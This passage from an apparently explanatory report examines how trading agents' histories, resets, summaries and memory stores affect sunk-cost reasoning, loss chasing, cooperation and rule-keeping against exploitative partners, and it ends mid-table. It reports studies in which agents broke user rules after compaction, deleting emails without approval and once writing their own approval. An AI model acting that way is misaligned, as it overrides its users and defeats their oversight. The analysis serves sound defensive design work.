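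When the first answer was visible, the two faults partly cancelled out. Gemma's confidence after contradicting advice was 0.09 too high, compared with 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers more than to hidden ones. All these models are old, so a developer would have to measure the size of the effect again for a current model.

### Money already spent

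An agent with a full history can also see what it has spent. The sunk-cost fallacy is to keep spending on something because of what one has already spent, when only future costs and benefits should count. If an agent reasoned this way, a trading partner could sell it a cheap first instalment of something worthless and then charge more for the rest. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether language models commit this fallacy.

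Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini an investment task from research on people. The model put 10 million dollars into one of two company divisions, read five years of results, and then divided another 20 million between the two. When its first choice had done badly, it gave that division only 4.65 million on average, and slightly more, 5.18 million, when a predecessor had made the bad choice. People in the original study spent the most on a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. In another version, o4-mini advised a vice-president who wanted to put more money into a failing division, and it supported the plan in none of 500 cases.

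The same model did much worse when two copies discussed the investment over three rounds of messages. They favoured the failing division in 46.2% of cases if one copy decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% if they decided as equals. These figures need checking because Barkett and colleagues report that the average share of money going to one division was 0.462 in the first group and 0.992 in the second, but 0.487 overall. Since the groups were nearly the same size, the overall figure should be about 0.73.

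They also had o4-mini play a finance executive who had championed a division for more than twenty years while it declined. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's tuition to pay, and held stock options tied to the division. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. This may be a sunk-cost effect, but the options also gave the executive a selfish reason to fund the division, whatever it had cost so far.

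Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found almost no effect from earlier investment. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, stories about troubled projects, with or without a sentence about earlier investment, and compared how often it chose to continue. The twelve versions of the test, with 160 answers each, varied the story, the personality in the prompt, and whether the prompt named the experiment. Mentioning the earlier investment made no difference in nine versions and changed the rate by at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three, compared with about 35 points in people. However, the stories stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so the model didn't have to work that out for itself, as it probably would when dealing with a trading partner.

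In Bose's stories and in the executive's, the experimenter wrote the description of the past. A trading agent's past builds up over many decisions, and its record may include its own acceptances and its reasons for them. Gemma's behaviour suggests that this difference matters, since it was attached only to answers it took to be its own. The lone investor in the test by Barkett and colleagues comes closer to a real history because the model made the first investment itself, but that was its only earlier decision. A model that ignores a loss described in a prompt could still behave badly after many trades of its own.

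### Chasing losses

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, among them GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA-3.1-8B, on a simulated slot machine. The models started each game with 100 dollars and played round by round until they stopped or went bankrupt. The machine paid out three times the stake 30% of the time, so every dollar bet lost 10 cents on average. Each model played 1,600 games with bets fixed at 10 dollars and 1,600 in which it could bet anything from 5 to 100 dollars. Depending on the model, between 0% and 3.1% of the fixed-bet games ended in bankruptcy, compared with 5% to 72% of the games in which the model chose its bets.

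Lee and colleagues measured loss chasing by how much the share of its remaining money that the model bet grew after a loss. This share grew by 58% on average when the model chose its bets and by 10% when it couldn't. The 10% arises because a fixed bet becomes a larger share as the money shrinks, since 10 dollars is 10% of 100 dollars but 11.1% of 90. The 58% overstates loss chasing because the measure counts any decrease as zero, so random changes in the bet also raise the average. After a win, the share grew by 28% on the same measure.

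In another experiment, LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt far more often when it could change its bet between rounds. It went bankrupt in 2% of games when the software set every bet at 70 dollars, and in 5% when the model picked a bet of up to 70 dollars once and had to keep it. When it could pick again every round under the same limit, it went bankrupt in 85%. Letting it bet its whole balance made no further difference. For Gemma-2-9B, being able to change the bet raised bankruptcies from 1% to 15%. Part of the gap arose because the models often declined to play with a fixed bet. LLaMA placed a bet in only 56 of 100 such games and Gemma in 21.

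Letting the model choose the size of each trade is dangerous, so a developer can have the software fix the sizes when the episode begins. Explicitly telling the models to maximize expected value also helped, reducing the difference between fixed and free betting.

It is less clear how much a reset would help, because Lee and colleagues varied the models' freedom to bet, not their memory. Deleting the history would remove the losing streak, but an agent with only 40 dollars left, for example, might still bet a large share of it just because its balance is low. To isolate the effect of the history, a tester would have to give two agents the same balance and show only one of them the losses.

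The experiments also show a weakness in relying on plans. In a related investment game, telling the models to set their own target increased the bankruptcy rate from 19% to 36%, and the models raised their target during play in nearly half of those games. Every gamble lost money on average, so a model that kept raising its target continued to lose money. A resolute chooser needs a record of its plan, but a model that can read its plan may still change it after each result.

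### Holding grudges

A long history also changes how an agent treats the other party. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play repeated games in which all players do well if they cooperate, but each can gain in the short run by taking advantage of the others. They tested seven models in four games of up to 500 rounds, and varied how many of the most recent rounds the players could see, from 0 to 80. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew.

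In the Trust Game, for example, two players each earn 10 points in a round if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 3.4% of the time with no history, 92.7% with two rounds of history and 7.3% with 80 rounds. Other models were steadier. Llama 3.3 70B almost always cooperated in the Public Goods Game, a three-player game about contributing to a shared pot, as long as it could see at least one past round.

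Long prompts can make models less reliable in general, so Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the history or its content caused the drop in cooperation. They kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, and it recovered less when more of the real rounds remained. This indicates that the content was the main cause. An agent given an invented history would be trusting its partner on false evidence, so the method isn't a remedy. A dishonest partner could also use it, by filling its messages with claims that the two have always worked well together.

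The models' written reasoning helps explain the decline. With longer histories, they wrote less about trust and mutual benefit but about as much about risk and betrayal. Telling them to answer without reasoning often reduced the decline. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B in the Trust Game with 80 rounds of history, where it cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it.

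Training can also help. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on samples of reasoning about long-term benefits, and its cooperation in the Trust Game with 80 rounds of history rose from 35% to 100%. They selected the samples for their style of reasoning, not for the final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have partly learned just to cooperate.

More cooperation doesn't always make an agent safer. A short memory helps when two copies of a model play each other, where mutual distrust leaves both worse off, but can hurt an agent whose partner cheats. Liu and colleagues also paired a player that saw two rounds of history with one that saw 80. In the Trust Game, the copy of Llama 4 Scout with the shorter memory cooperated 32% of the time and its partner 4%, so it was much more often the one that cooperated and got nothing in return. An agent that cooperates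 100% of the time, like the retrained Mistral, would be even easier to exploit.

Cooperation was usually highest when the models could see five rounds or fewer, so a developer might show an agent only its latest trades. The agent could then miss a loop, because to recognize that a trade completes a loop of *n* trades, it has to see the *n* − 1 trades before it. Two past trades are enough to expose the loop with Alex's three computers. But if the agent's preferences run in a circle of four, the partner can add a fourth computer, and an agent that sees only two past trades will no longer see the trade that started the loop when the last offer arrives.

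### Arguments that build up

In a long negotiation, the history also contains the partner's arguments. For *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after the models debated a topic or read about it. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions.

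Some of these changes would have happened if the experimenters had just asked again. This can't have been common for GPT-5's political views, since only 1.7% of them changed after it did its own research on the web. But the debates used different questions, and Geng and colleagues chose topics on which models often disagree, so GPT-5 may have had less settled views on them to begin with.

The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position. After the debates, GPT-5's choices shifted in 40.6% of cases and Claude's in 40.0%. Claude's actions changed more often than its stated views. When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, stated views mostly changed early, while actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. If trading agents behave the same way, an agent could state its client's limits correctly while its trades increasingly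 depart from them. Asking the agent about its instructions wouldn't reveal the problem, so a developer would need to check the trades themselves.

An agent can also become less patient during an episode without anyone arguing against waiting. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung gave agents 20 chances to take a reward immediately, which ended the episode, or to keep waiting. They ran 84,540 episodes with eight families of models. Agents that took the reward early tended to give impulsive reasons, while those that took it later wrote more about fatigue or about costs and benefits. A language model doesn't get tired, so these mentions of fatigue probably come from reading a long record of waiting. The stated reasons may not be the real causes, but an agent whose reasons depend on how long it has waited may not carry out a plan it made at the start.

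### What a reset removes and what it destroys

An episodic reset deletes the agent's old answers, the record of its losing streak, its grievances and its partner's arguments. But much of that text also protects the agent from exploitation.

| In the history | Possible harm while it stays | Possible harm once it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's earlier answers | It repeats its mistakes | The partner can retry offers it refused |
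| Its losses | It takes bigger risks to win the money back | It can't tell that it is losing |
| The partner's behaviour | It won't cooperate again after a quarrel | It trusts a partner that has cheated it |
| The partner's arguments | Its choices drift | It also forgets the arguments that were right |
| Its plan | It rewrites the plan after each result | It can't carry the plan out |
| Options it turned down | Little, if it follows Thornley's policy | It accepts something worse than what it gave up |

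A record of the partner's behaviour is hard to replace. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, most models rarely cooperated when they had no history, because they couldn't reward good behaviour or punish bad. A reset is therefore quite different from a short window. An agent that always sees the last two rounds can respond to its partner every time, but one that resets after every second round makes half its decisions with no history.

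In the lottery ticket example, the resolute agent paid 50 dollars once for the 20% chance of 4,000 dollars and then kept that ticket, so the partner made no profit on average. Suppose the software resets the agent before the draw. If the agent is still in play afterwards, it no longer remembers its plan and makes the second swap too. This raises the partner's average profit to 62.50 dollars, the same as from a naive chooser. The agent would have lost nothing on average if the reset had come a day earlier or a day later.

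### Resetting at fixed times

The simplest schedule resets the agent at a fixed time, such as midnight. A partner that knows the schedule can swap B for the agent's A at five to midnight, then offer A back for a dollar just after midnight, when the agent no longer has the record that Thornley's policy needs. The agent can lose this way at most once per reset, so resetting less often means fewer of these losses, but it also gives loss chasing and drift more time to develop.

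A simple model shows how a developer might balance the two. Suppose the partner gains *c* dollars from every reset, and each past offer in the history adds *h* dollars to the agent's expected loss on the next one. If the agent resets after every *L* offers, its average loss per offer is about

*hL*/2 + *c*/*L*

This is lowest when *L* = √(2*c*/*h*). With *c* = 1 dollar and *h* = 0.02 cents, the agent should reset every 100 offers, and it loses about 2 cents per offer. If the gaps in the agent's preferences are wide enough for the partner to take 25 dollars at each reset, the best interval is 500 offers and the loss is 10 cents per offer. The effects of a longer history may not grow this steadily in practice. For example, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 92% with two rounds of history to 36% with five, and then declined more slowly. The developer would have to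 measure the curve for each agent.

Random reset times make it harder to plan a trade around midnight, but a partner that can easily repeat offers doesn't need to know when the reset took place. It can keep offering A back for a dollar until the agent accepts.

### Resetting between tasks

Resetting usually works better at the end of a task, because the agent then has no unfinished plan to forget. But a conversation can end before the task does. An agent that has booked a flight but not a hotel still needs to know which city it chose. An agent also needs to remember that it promised to deliver something next week, or that it bought a ticket for a draw that hasn't happened yet.

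Whether a reset is safe depends on what the agent owns as well as what it has promised. If it ends a task holding B, which it took in exchange for A, the partner can sell A back to it after the reset. The safest time to reset is therefore when the agent has settled its promises and no longer holds anything the same partner might trade to get back. An agent that buys supplies for a client reaches this point each time it hands over an order, but one that manages a portfolio may never reach it, in which case every reset is risky.

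### Resets that a partner can trigger

If the software treats every conversation as a new episode, the partner can choose when the agent forgets by closing the chat and opening another, or by not replying until the session times out. If the software resets the agent whenever its context is full, the partner can trigger a reset by sending long messages.

Resetting between episodes can cancel the whole benefit of keeping a history. Suppose an agent accepts a low offer 5% of the time when it first sees it, and always stands by a refusal it can see. In a single conversation, the partner has a 5% chance of success however often it asks. If the partner opens a new conversation after each refusal, it has a 92% chance of success within 50 tries, the same as with a fresh-context agent.

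The same happens to the protection against sourings. In the 40-offer illustration, Thornley's policy with three scheduled wipes cut the agent's sourings from an average of 9.75 to at most three. But if the partner can trigger a reset after each accepted swap, the policy never blocks anything, and the average goes back to 9.75. The limit of one souring per wipe still holds, but it doesn't cap the total when the partner can trigger as many wipes as it likes.

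A large loss is a less obvious trigger. A developer might reset the agent after each one to keep it from chasing losses. If a partner caused the loss by cheating, the agent would then have no record of the cheating when they next traded. It would be safer to stop trading for the day, or to block that partner, and reset the agent only after a person has reviewed the loss.

The software can make these tricks harder by tying an episode to the partner and the client's open positions instead of to a conversation. If the same partner comes back in a new chat, the agent gets the old history back, and a timeout only pauses the episode. The software needs a reliable way to identify the partner, because the partner could otherwise return under another name. It can also limit the number of resets per week and delay any reset until unfinished trades are complete. If the history then grows too long for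 the model to read, the agent has to stop trading until someone closes the open positions, or continue with a shortened version.

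## Replacing the history with a summary

An agent with open positions can rarely stop trading just because its history has grown too long. Most long-running agents instead summarize the history and continue from the summary.

### How compaction works

Compaction starts when the history reaches a set share of what the model can read. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the trigger as

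ℓ(*H*) ≥ *αL*

where ℓ(*H*) is the length of the history in tokens, *L* is the model's limit and *α* is the chosen share. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and *α* = 0.8, compaction starts at about 102,000 tokens. Coding tools usually wait until the context is 90% to 95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

The software then sends the history and a summarizing prompt to a model. Anthropic's default prompt calls for anything that would help to continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The prompt doesn't mention rules or promises. Another widely used prompt, called Pi, has a separate heading for the user's constraints and preferences.

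Some text bypasses the summarizer. The software usually copies the developer's fixed instructions and the latest exchange word for word, and the agent restarts with these and the summary. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, write the new summary as

*M*ₜ = *C*(*P*, *M*ₜ₋₁, *H*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

where *C* is the summarizing model, *P* the fixed instructions, *M*ₜ₋₁ the previous summary, *H*ₜ the history since then and *R*ₜ the latest exchange. After the restart the agent sees only *P*, *M*ₜ and *R*ₜ. The next summary starts from *M*ₜ, so a detail that appears in none of the three won't come back unless someone repeats it or the agent looks it up.

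When Wang and colleagues compacted histories of 100,000 tokens, the summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the originals. If each trade took 50 tokens, a history of that length would hold 2,000 trades, and its summary would be about 550 tokens, enough to copy out eleven of them. Longer histories don't get much longer summaries. With the Pi prompt, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 631 for a 100,000-token one.

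### Why a rule disappears

Wang and colleagues planted a user's standing rule in each history, such as an instruction to draft emails but never send them. On records of agents using tools, the best open model and prompt kept about 90% of the rules given in the first message of 10,000-token histories, but only 36% of those in the first message of 100,000-token ones. In the longer histories, it kept 57% of the rules from the middle and 80% of those from the last message. An agent that needs to remember what it gave up at the start could therefore lose that information when a long history is summarized.

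Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions that users gave in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a summarizing model keeps what it needs to continue the task and omits rules because it can continue without them, though perhaps not correctly. An agent that forgets what it was building can look at its files, but the files don't show what it was told not to touch. Similarly, refusing a trade doesn't change the agent's account, so the agent can't rediscover the refusal by checking what it owns.

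Asking the summarizer to keep the rules doesn't reliably preserve them. Salle and colleagues used a prompt that asked for constraints "that should persist", on a task with three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, because later summaries drew on earlier ones that had already lost a rule. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

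*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) found a similar decline in 20 real sets of agent instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to halve the text in each round and keep every safety rule word for word. It kept 53% of the rules after one round and 10% after five. In the one-round comparison, the researchers cut any output that ran over its limit before scoring it, which may explain part of the loss.

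### How a guess becomes an apparent fact

A summary can also contain things that never happened or that nobody asked for. In one of Min and Chen's tests, a user told an agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summarizer rewrote this as a to-do item to send the friend the list of movies. The agent then sent every title it had found, including those the friend hadn't asked for.

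Min and Chen collected 29 summarizing prompts from popular agent systems. Under 21 of them, the summary must include decisions or next steps, so the summarizer has to work out a plan as well as report events. They also studied 667 summaries written with the prompt of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and had another model search the tool outputs and the previous summary for the source of each entry. That model found no source for 68% of the open to-dos, compared with 3% of the entries listing exact names and numbers. These shares are upper bounds because the model tended to miss sources that existed.

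Min and Chen also traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a particular summary entry. Of these entries, 22 were not supported by any tool output, and three contradicted a tool output. This doesn't show how often such entries do harm, since agents presumably follow summaries in successful runs too.

The summary in the opening illustration had the same flaw. It ended with "Next step: consider further upgrades", although the client had never asked for more upgrades. After the restart, the agent couldn't tell whether the client had requested this step or the summarizer had added it.

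Min and Chen's remedy is to delete, after each compaction, every entry that has no source. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. For a trading agent, it would delete too much. A resolute chooser writes its own plan, so the filter would probably delete the plan along with the guesses. Labelling each entry as a client instruction, an agent's plan or a summarizer's suggestion would keep the plan and still show where it came from.

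### Do agents then break the rules?

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether losing a rule changes what an agent does. Seven models each did nine tasks three times. Every session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, continued with a long stretch of ordinary work, and ended with a request that would naturally lead the agent to break the rule.

No model broke the rule when it had the full history. After the history was summarized once, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that had never seen the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so one summary removed nearly two thirds of the rule's effect.

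Three other models then judged whether 81 of the summaries still contained the rule. By majority vote, 18 did. None of those 18 sessions ended in a violation, compared with 40% of the other 63. The sessions that kept the rule might have differed in other ways, so Chen also edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when Chen put it back into the same summary. It also never broke a visible rule in a full history of 5,900 tokens, which suggests that length alone wasn't the cause, though many agents work with much longer histories.

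The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. On five company-specific rules, GLM-5.1 committed violations 7% of the time when working from its own summaries and 53% when working from DeepSeek's. A developer who tests only the trading model could therefore miss a weakness in a cheaper model that writes the summaries.

The 30% figure depends on how short the summaries are. When Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The increase also depends on the kind of rule. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, but by only 6 for rules such as not deleting a production database, which the models often follow without instruction. A client's trading limits are more like the company policies, since no model could infer them.

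Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on a mailbox of 460 emails. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, with the condition "don't act until I tell you to". The software compacted the history at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then told the agent to keep going without approving anything. The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but deleted some afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary omitted the condition.

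The 100 sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases, so they are weaker evidence than 100 separate trials. Only five of the 20 summaries kept the condition, even though the Pi prompt has a heading for it. The agent deleted mail in 2 of the 25 sessions that continued from these five, and in 28 of the other 75. When the scripted user repeated the condition right after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of them, the agent itself wrote something like an approval and then acted on it.

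The experiment was modelled on a real incident. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted that she had told her OpenClaw assistant to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. By her account, the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. This explanation does not come from an independent investigation.

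### Evidence that the effect may be small

Salle and colleagues looked for the same effect in long programming tasks and didn't clearly find it. Their agents had to rebuild an existing program and were not allowed to copy it, use the internet or wrap the original. For each summary and each rule, the researchers checked whether the summary still contained the rule and whether the agent broke it before the next summary. Agents broke the rule in 23 of the 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of the 1,040 cases where the summary had kept it (0.3%). If dropping a rule made no difference, a gap this large would still arise by chance about a third of the time.

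The real coding sessions gave a similar result. Among instructions that became relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%), but the difference could also be due to chance. Compaction can't explain some of the cheating, because in 10 of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule of the programming task, it had already done so before the first summary.

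These results don't show that dropping a rule is harmless, because the main comparison had only 26 violations and could easily miss a real doubling of the risk. The studies also differ in how often a forgotten rule comes up. Chen ended every session with a request that invited a violation, while half of the dropped instructions in the real coding sessions never became relevant again. A trading partner chooses the offers, so it can keep returning to whatever the agent may have forgotten. Chen's design therefore better matches an agent with a hostile partner, while the coding sessions better match an agent whose partners aren't trying to exploit it.

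### One trading log, two summaries

These experiments all concern instructions. None measured whether summaries preserve a trading agent's refusals and plans, or how much a partner gains when these are lost, so applying the results to trades is an inference.

A client owns camera A and 100 dollars. The client has no settled preference among cameras A, B and C, even if one of them costs a few dollars more, but always prefers more money with the same camera. The fixed instructions of the client's agent include Thornley's policy of never accepting anything worse than an option it has turned down. The agent's log contains twelve offers.

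| Offers | What the partner proposes | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera B for camera A, no fee | Accept |
| 2 to 7 | Camera A for camera B and a fee, which falls from 6 dollars to 1 | Refuse |
| 8 to 12 | Camera C for camera B and a fee, which falls from 9 dollars to 5 | Refuse |

After the first trade, the agent also noted a plan to keep B until the client tests it on Friday. One summarizer writes:

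> Holding: camera B. Balance: 100 dollars.

Another writes:

> Holding: camera B. Balance: 100 dollars. Turned down: camera A with 100 dollars, camera C with 95 dollars. Plan: keep B until the client tests it on Friday.

Both summaries are accurate. In the thirteenth offer, the partner again offers camera A in exchange for camera B and 1 dollar. With the longer summary, the agent can see that it would end up with camera A and 99 dollars, which is worse than the camera A and 100 dollars it gave up, so it refuses. With the shorter summary, it still has Thornley's policy but can't apply it because it has no record of what it gave up. If it accepts half the time when it has no preference, it has a 50% chance of paying a dollar to get its own camera back.

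Suppose the partner instead offers camera C for camera B and 3 dollars. The agent would end up with camera C and 97 dollars, which is better than the camera C and 95 dollars it refused earlier, so the policy allows the trade. The agent's only reason to refuse is the plan. Without it, the agent may accept, and the client would then have no camera B to test on Friday.

Fixed instructions don't solve this problem, because the developer writes them before trading starts and can't include what the agent will later turn down. The software does copy the developer's system message unchanged, and Chen found that a rule in that message had the same effect after compaction as before.

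The longer summary contains everything the policy needs, although it is much shorter than the log. The agent turned down twelve options, counting the camera A it gave away, and the summary lists only two. Two are enough because the client's preferences are transitive. Anything worse than camera A with 95 dollars is also worse than camera A with 100 dollars, so the list needs only the 100-dollar version. The software needs to keep only the highest balance at which the agent turned down each item, and the policy will respond to every future offer as it would with the full log. This shortcut wouldn't be safe if the client's preferences were circular.

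For an agent that follows the policy, a summary that omits this list has the same effect as a memory wipe, so the earlier limit of one souring per wipe applies. With one-dollar fees and a compaction every few thousand trades, the loss is negligible unless the partner can trigger compaction.

### What to keep, condense and omit

Zerhoudi and colleagues propose sorting an agent's knowledge by how much loss it tolerates. The summarizer must keep safety rules intact, but it can reword a procedure if it still has the same effect, merge soft preferences, and discard past events. They also propose treating an item as a rule if removing it could make some action unsafe. This second test is better for a trading log, which a summarizer might otherwise discard as a list of past events. The entry "turned down camera A with 100 dollars" counts as a rule under this test because removing it lets the agent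 buy the camera back at a loss.

For a trading agent, that suggests the following division.

| Treatment | Contents |
|---|---|
| Keep exactly | The client's instructions and limits; promises, with dates and amounts; what the agent holds now and what it started with; the best version of each item it has turned down; the current plan |
| Condense | How each partner has behaved, as counts and totals; the main reason for the plan; a partner's factual claims, labelled as claims |
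| Omit | Offers that a better refused offer makes redundant; pressure and flattery; next steps that neither the client nor the agent chose; what the agent paid for each thing it holds |

Past costs need the most care, because they can be useful evidence or a bad reason to keep spending. The agent should see its starting and current positions, since the difference may reveal a money pump. It should also see the total fees it has paid each partner. It doesn't need a round-by-round account of a losing streak, which might encourage it to chase its losses.

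However, omitting the price paid for a particular item from the summary is an easy precaution, because experiments have had mixed results on whether sunk costs influence models' decisions. The exception is a price that affects the future, for example because the client can return the camera for a refund or will owe tax on the sale.

It's safer to keep the exact items out of the summarizer's hands. Chen had the software store each rule separately and add it back word for word after every compaction. In the main experiment, this reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and used about 47 tokens. The agents didn't become too cautious either. In a separate test with three models, they completed 99% of the actions the rules allowed.

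Wang and colleagues automated the storing as well. A small model read each user message and copied any standing rule into a list, which the software attached to the summary. The lists contained 90% to 95% of the rules, while the summaries alone contained 1% to 12% on average. For a trading agent, ordinary software can fill in most of the list from the ledger and the log of offers, without a model. An agent can still ignore a rule it has just read, as the 13 sessions with a repeated condition show, so the software should also block any trade that the client has forbidden outright.

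### Training agents to work across summaries

Developers can also train a model to cope with compaction, and Salle and colleagues describe several attempts. The coding-tool company Cursor has its Composer model summarize its own work during reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Another system, ReSum, trains a separate summarizer and then trains the agent to reason from the summaries.

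The information that such training preserves probably depends on what it rewards. In the programming and model-training tasks that Salle and colleagues ran, average scores were about the same however many compactions a run went through. When they gave a score of zero to every run that broke a rule, average scores were lower for runs with more compactions. Those runs were also longer, so the compactions may not have caused the decline. Even so, training on scores without this penalty would not reward a model for keeping the rules in its summaries.

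A developer could instead train a trading agent on episodes that span several compactions, have a simulated partner repeat old offers after each compaction, and subtract the partner's gains from the reward. The agent would then have a reason to record the offers it had rejected. Training would also need many different partners, because an agent trained against only one might learn to record only that partner's tricks.

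## Storing memories across episodes

A summary is enough to get an agent through one long task, but an agent that trades for the same client for months also needs records that last after the task ends. A memory store can keep them. In principle, such an agent could follow Thornley's policy indefinitely, because it would never forget what it had turned down, but several steps must succeed before a refusal can affect a later trade, and any of them can fail.

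### Four operations and one offer

In the earlier example of the client with the cameras, the agent swaps camera A for camera B and finishes its task. A week later, in a new episode, the partner again offers camera A in exchange for camera B and 1 dollar. The agent should refuse, because it would end up with camera A and 99 dollars, and it had camera A and 100 dollars before the first swap.

The first memory operation is writing, in which a model often selects what to save when a task ends. If it saves "swapped A for B, partner reliable" but leaves out the balance, the agent loses information it needs to detect a losing sequence of trades.

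Retrieval then selects entries for the current decision. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Each entry pairs a past task with what the agent did. The software measures how similar each past task is to the new one, often by comparing numerical representations of the two texts, and adds the few closest entries to the prompt. If it fetches three entries, and three old notes about camera prices resemble the offer more closely than the refusal does, the refusal is left out of the prompt.

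Many systems also update entries as new information arrives. A model might merge the refusal with other notes into "be careful with camera swaps", which contains no balance for the policy to compare. Finally, the software deletes entries to save space. One rule that Xiong and colleagues tested deletes entries that the software has rarely retrieved during a set period. That may suit a collection of examples, but a promise to deliver a camera in six months could go unread for five months and be deleted before the delivery is due.

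If the software doesn't fetch a saved commitment, the commitment isn't in the record, and the agent is exactly as likely to accept a trade as if it had never saved the commitment. An agent that promised camera B to one buyer can therefore sell it to another even though the promise is in its store, and the client still owes the first buyer a camera.

### The cost of a missed search

Suppose the 40 offers in the earlier illustration arrive one per day, and each day is a new episode. The agent loses $9.75 on average if it has no memory, and nothing if it has a perfect memory store and follows Thornley's policy.

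Suppose the search randomly misses the relevant refusal one time in ten, and the agent accepts half the time when it sees no refusal. After its first swap, it makes each forbidden swap with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. Over the 40 days, it loses about $1.20 on average, so even an unreliable store prevents most of the loss.

But misses are unlikely to be random, because the search depends on the text of the offer, which the partner writes. If the partner finds wording that fails to retrieve the refusal, such as a description of the camera instead of its name, it can use the same wording every day. The average loss then returns to 9.75 dollars.

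### Recalling a preference and acting on it

In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested whether agents act on what they remember. They took 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users and worked each into a conversation in three ways, from a plain statement to a hint. They gave 16 systems two tests of each preference. One asked about it directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). The other set a task where the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. To pass the second test, the system had to take the preference into account better than the same model did without any memory. GPT-5 judged the answers.

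The *utilization rate* is the share of correctly recalled preferences that the system also acted on. GPT-4o, with the whole history in its prompt, recalled 99% of the plainly stated preferences but acted on only 38% of the ones it recalled. The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on about two thirds of what it recalled. A memory store can raise this rate. GPT-4o-mini's utilization rate was 16.3% when it read the full history and 54.6% with Mem0, which extracts short facts from conversations and retrieves them.

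Feng and colleagues examined the 722 cases where the Mem0 agent recalled a preference but failed to act on it. They first put the original conversation into the prompt, which fixed 31% of the cases, so the search had been at fault in those. Stating the preference plainly fixed another 53%, where the model had apparently not inferred it from the conversation. In the remaining 16%, the model failed to act on the preference even when it was stated plainly.

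For plainly stated user preferences, retrieval caused nearly half the failures. The agent could recall these preferences when asked about them, because a question about allergies leads the software to search for allergies, but a request for a picnic plan may not. A trading agent could fail the same way. It may answer correctly when a developer asks whether it has promised camera B to anyone, then sell the camera when it receives an offer that doesn't mention promises. The software should search for promises about an item whenever the agent is about to give it up.

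The users were invented. Most of the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is now old, so current agents may do better. But each preference appeared in only one passage with little competing information, and Feng and colleagues expect the gap to be wider in real use.

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had five models trade cryptocurrencies and US stocks with pretend money at live prices for about 30 days, with and without a memory store. Positions and balances carried over in both versions. GPT-5.4 searched its store 332 times but saved only one entry. Gemini 3.1 Pro saved 93 entries and got the lowest score for using them, 0.50 out of 1, while Grok 4.20 saved 12 and got the highest, 0.86.

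With memory, all five models had smaller worst losses, by 0.05 to 0.83 percentage points. Total returns rose for two models and fell for three, including a drop of 6.5 points for Qwen3-Max. These comparisons cover a single month, so chance may explain much of the difference in returns. The agents also traded at market prices, with no partner choosing offers to exploit what they had forgotten.

### How one bad trade becomes many

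Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps if the stored output was right. They tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Each began with 100 or 180 examples and then did 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right under four rules for saving new examples.

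| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
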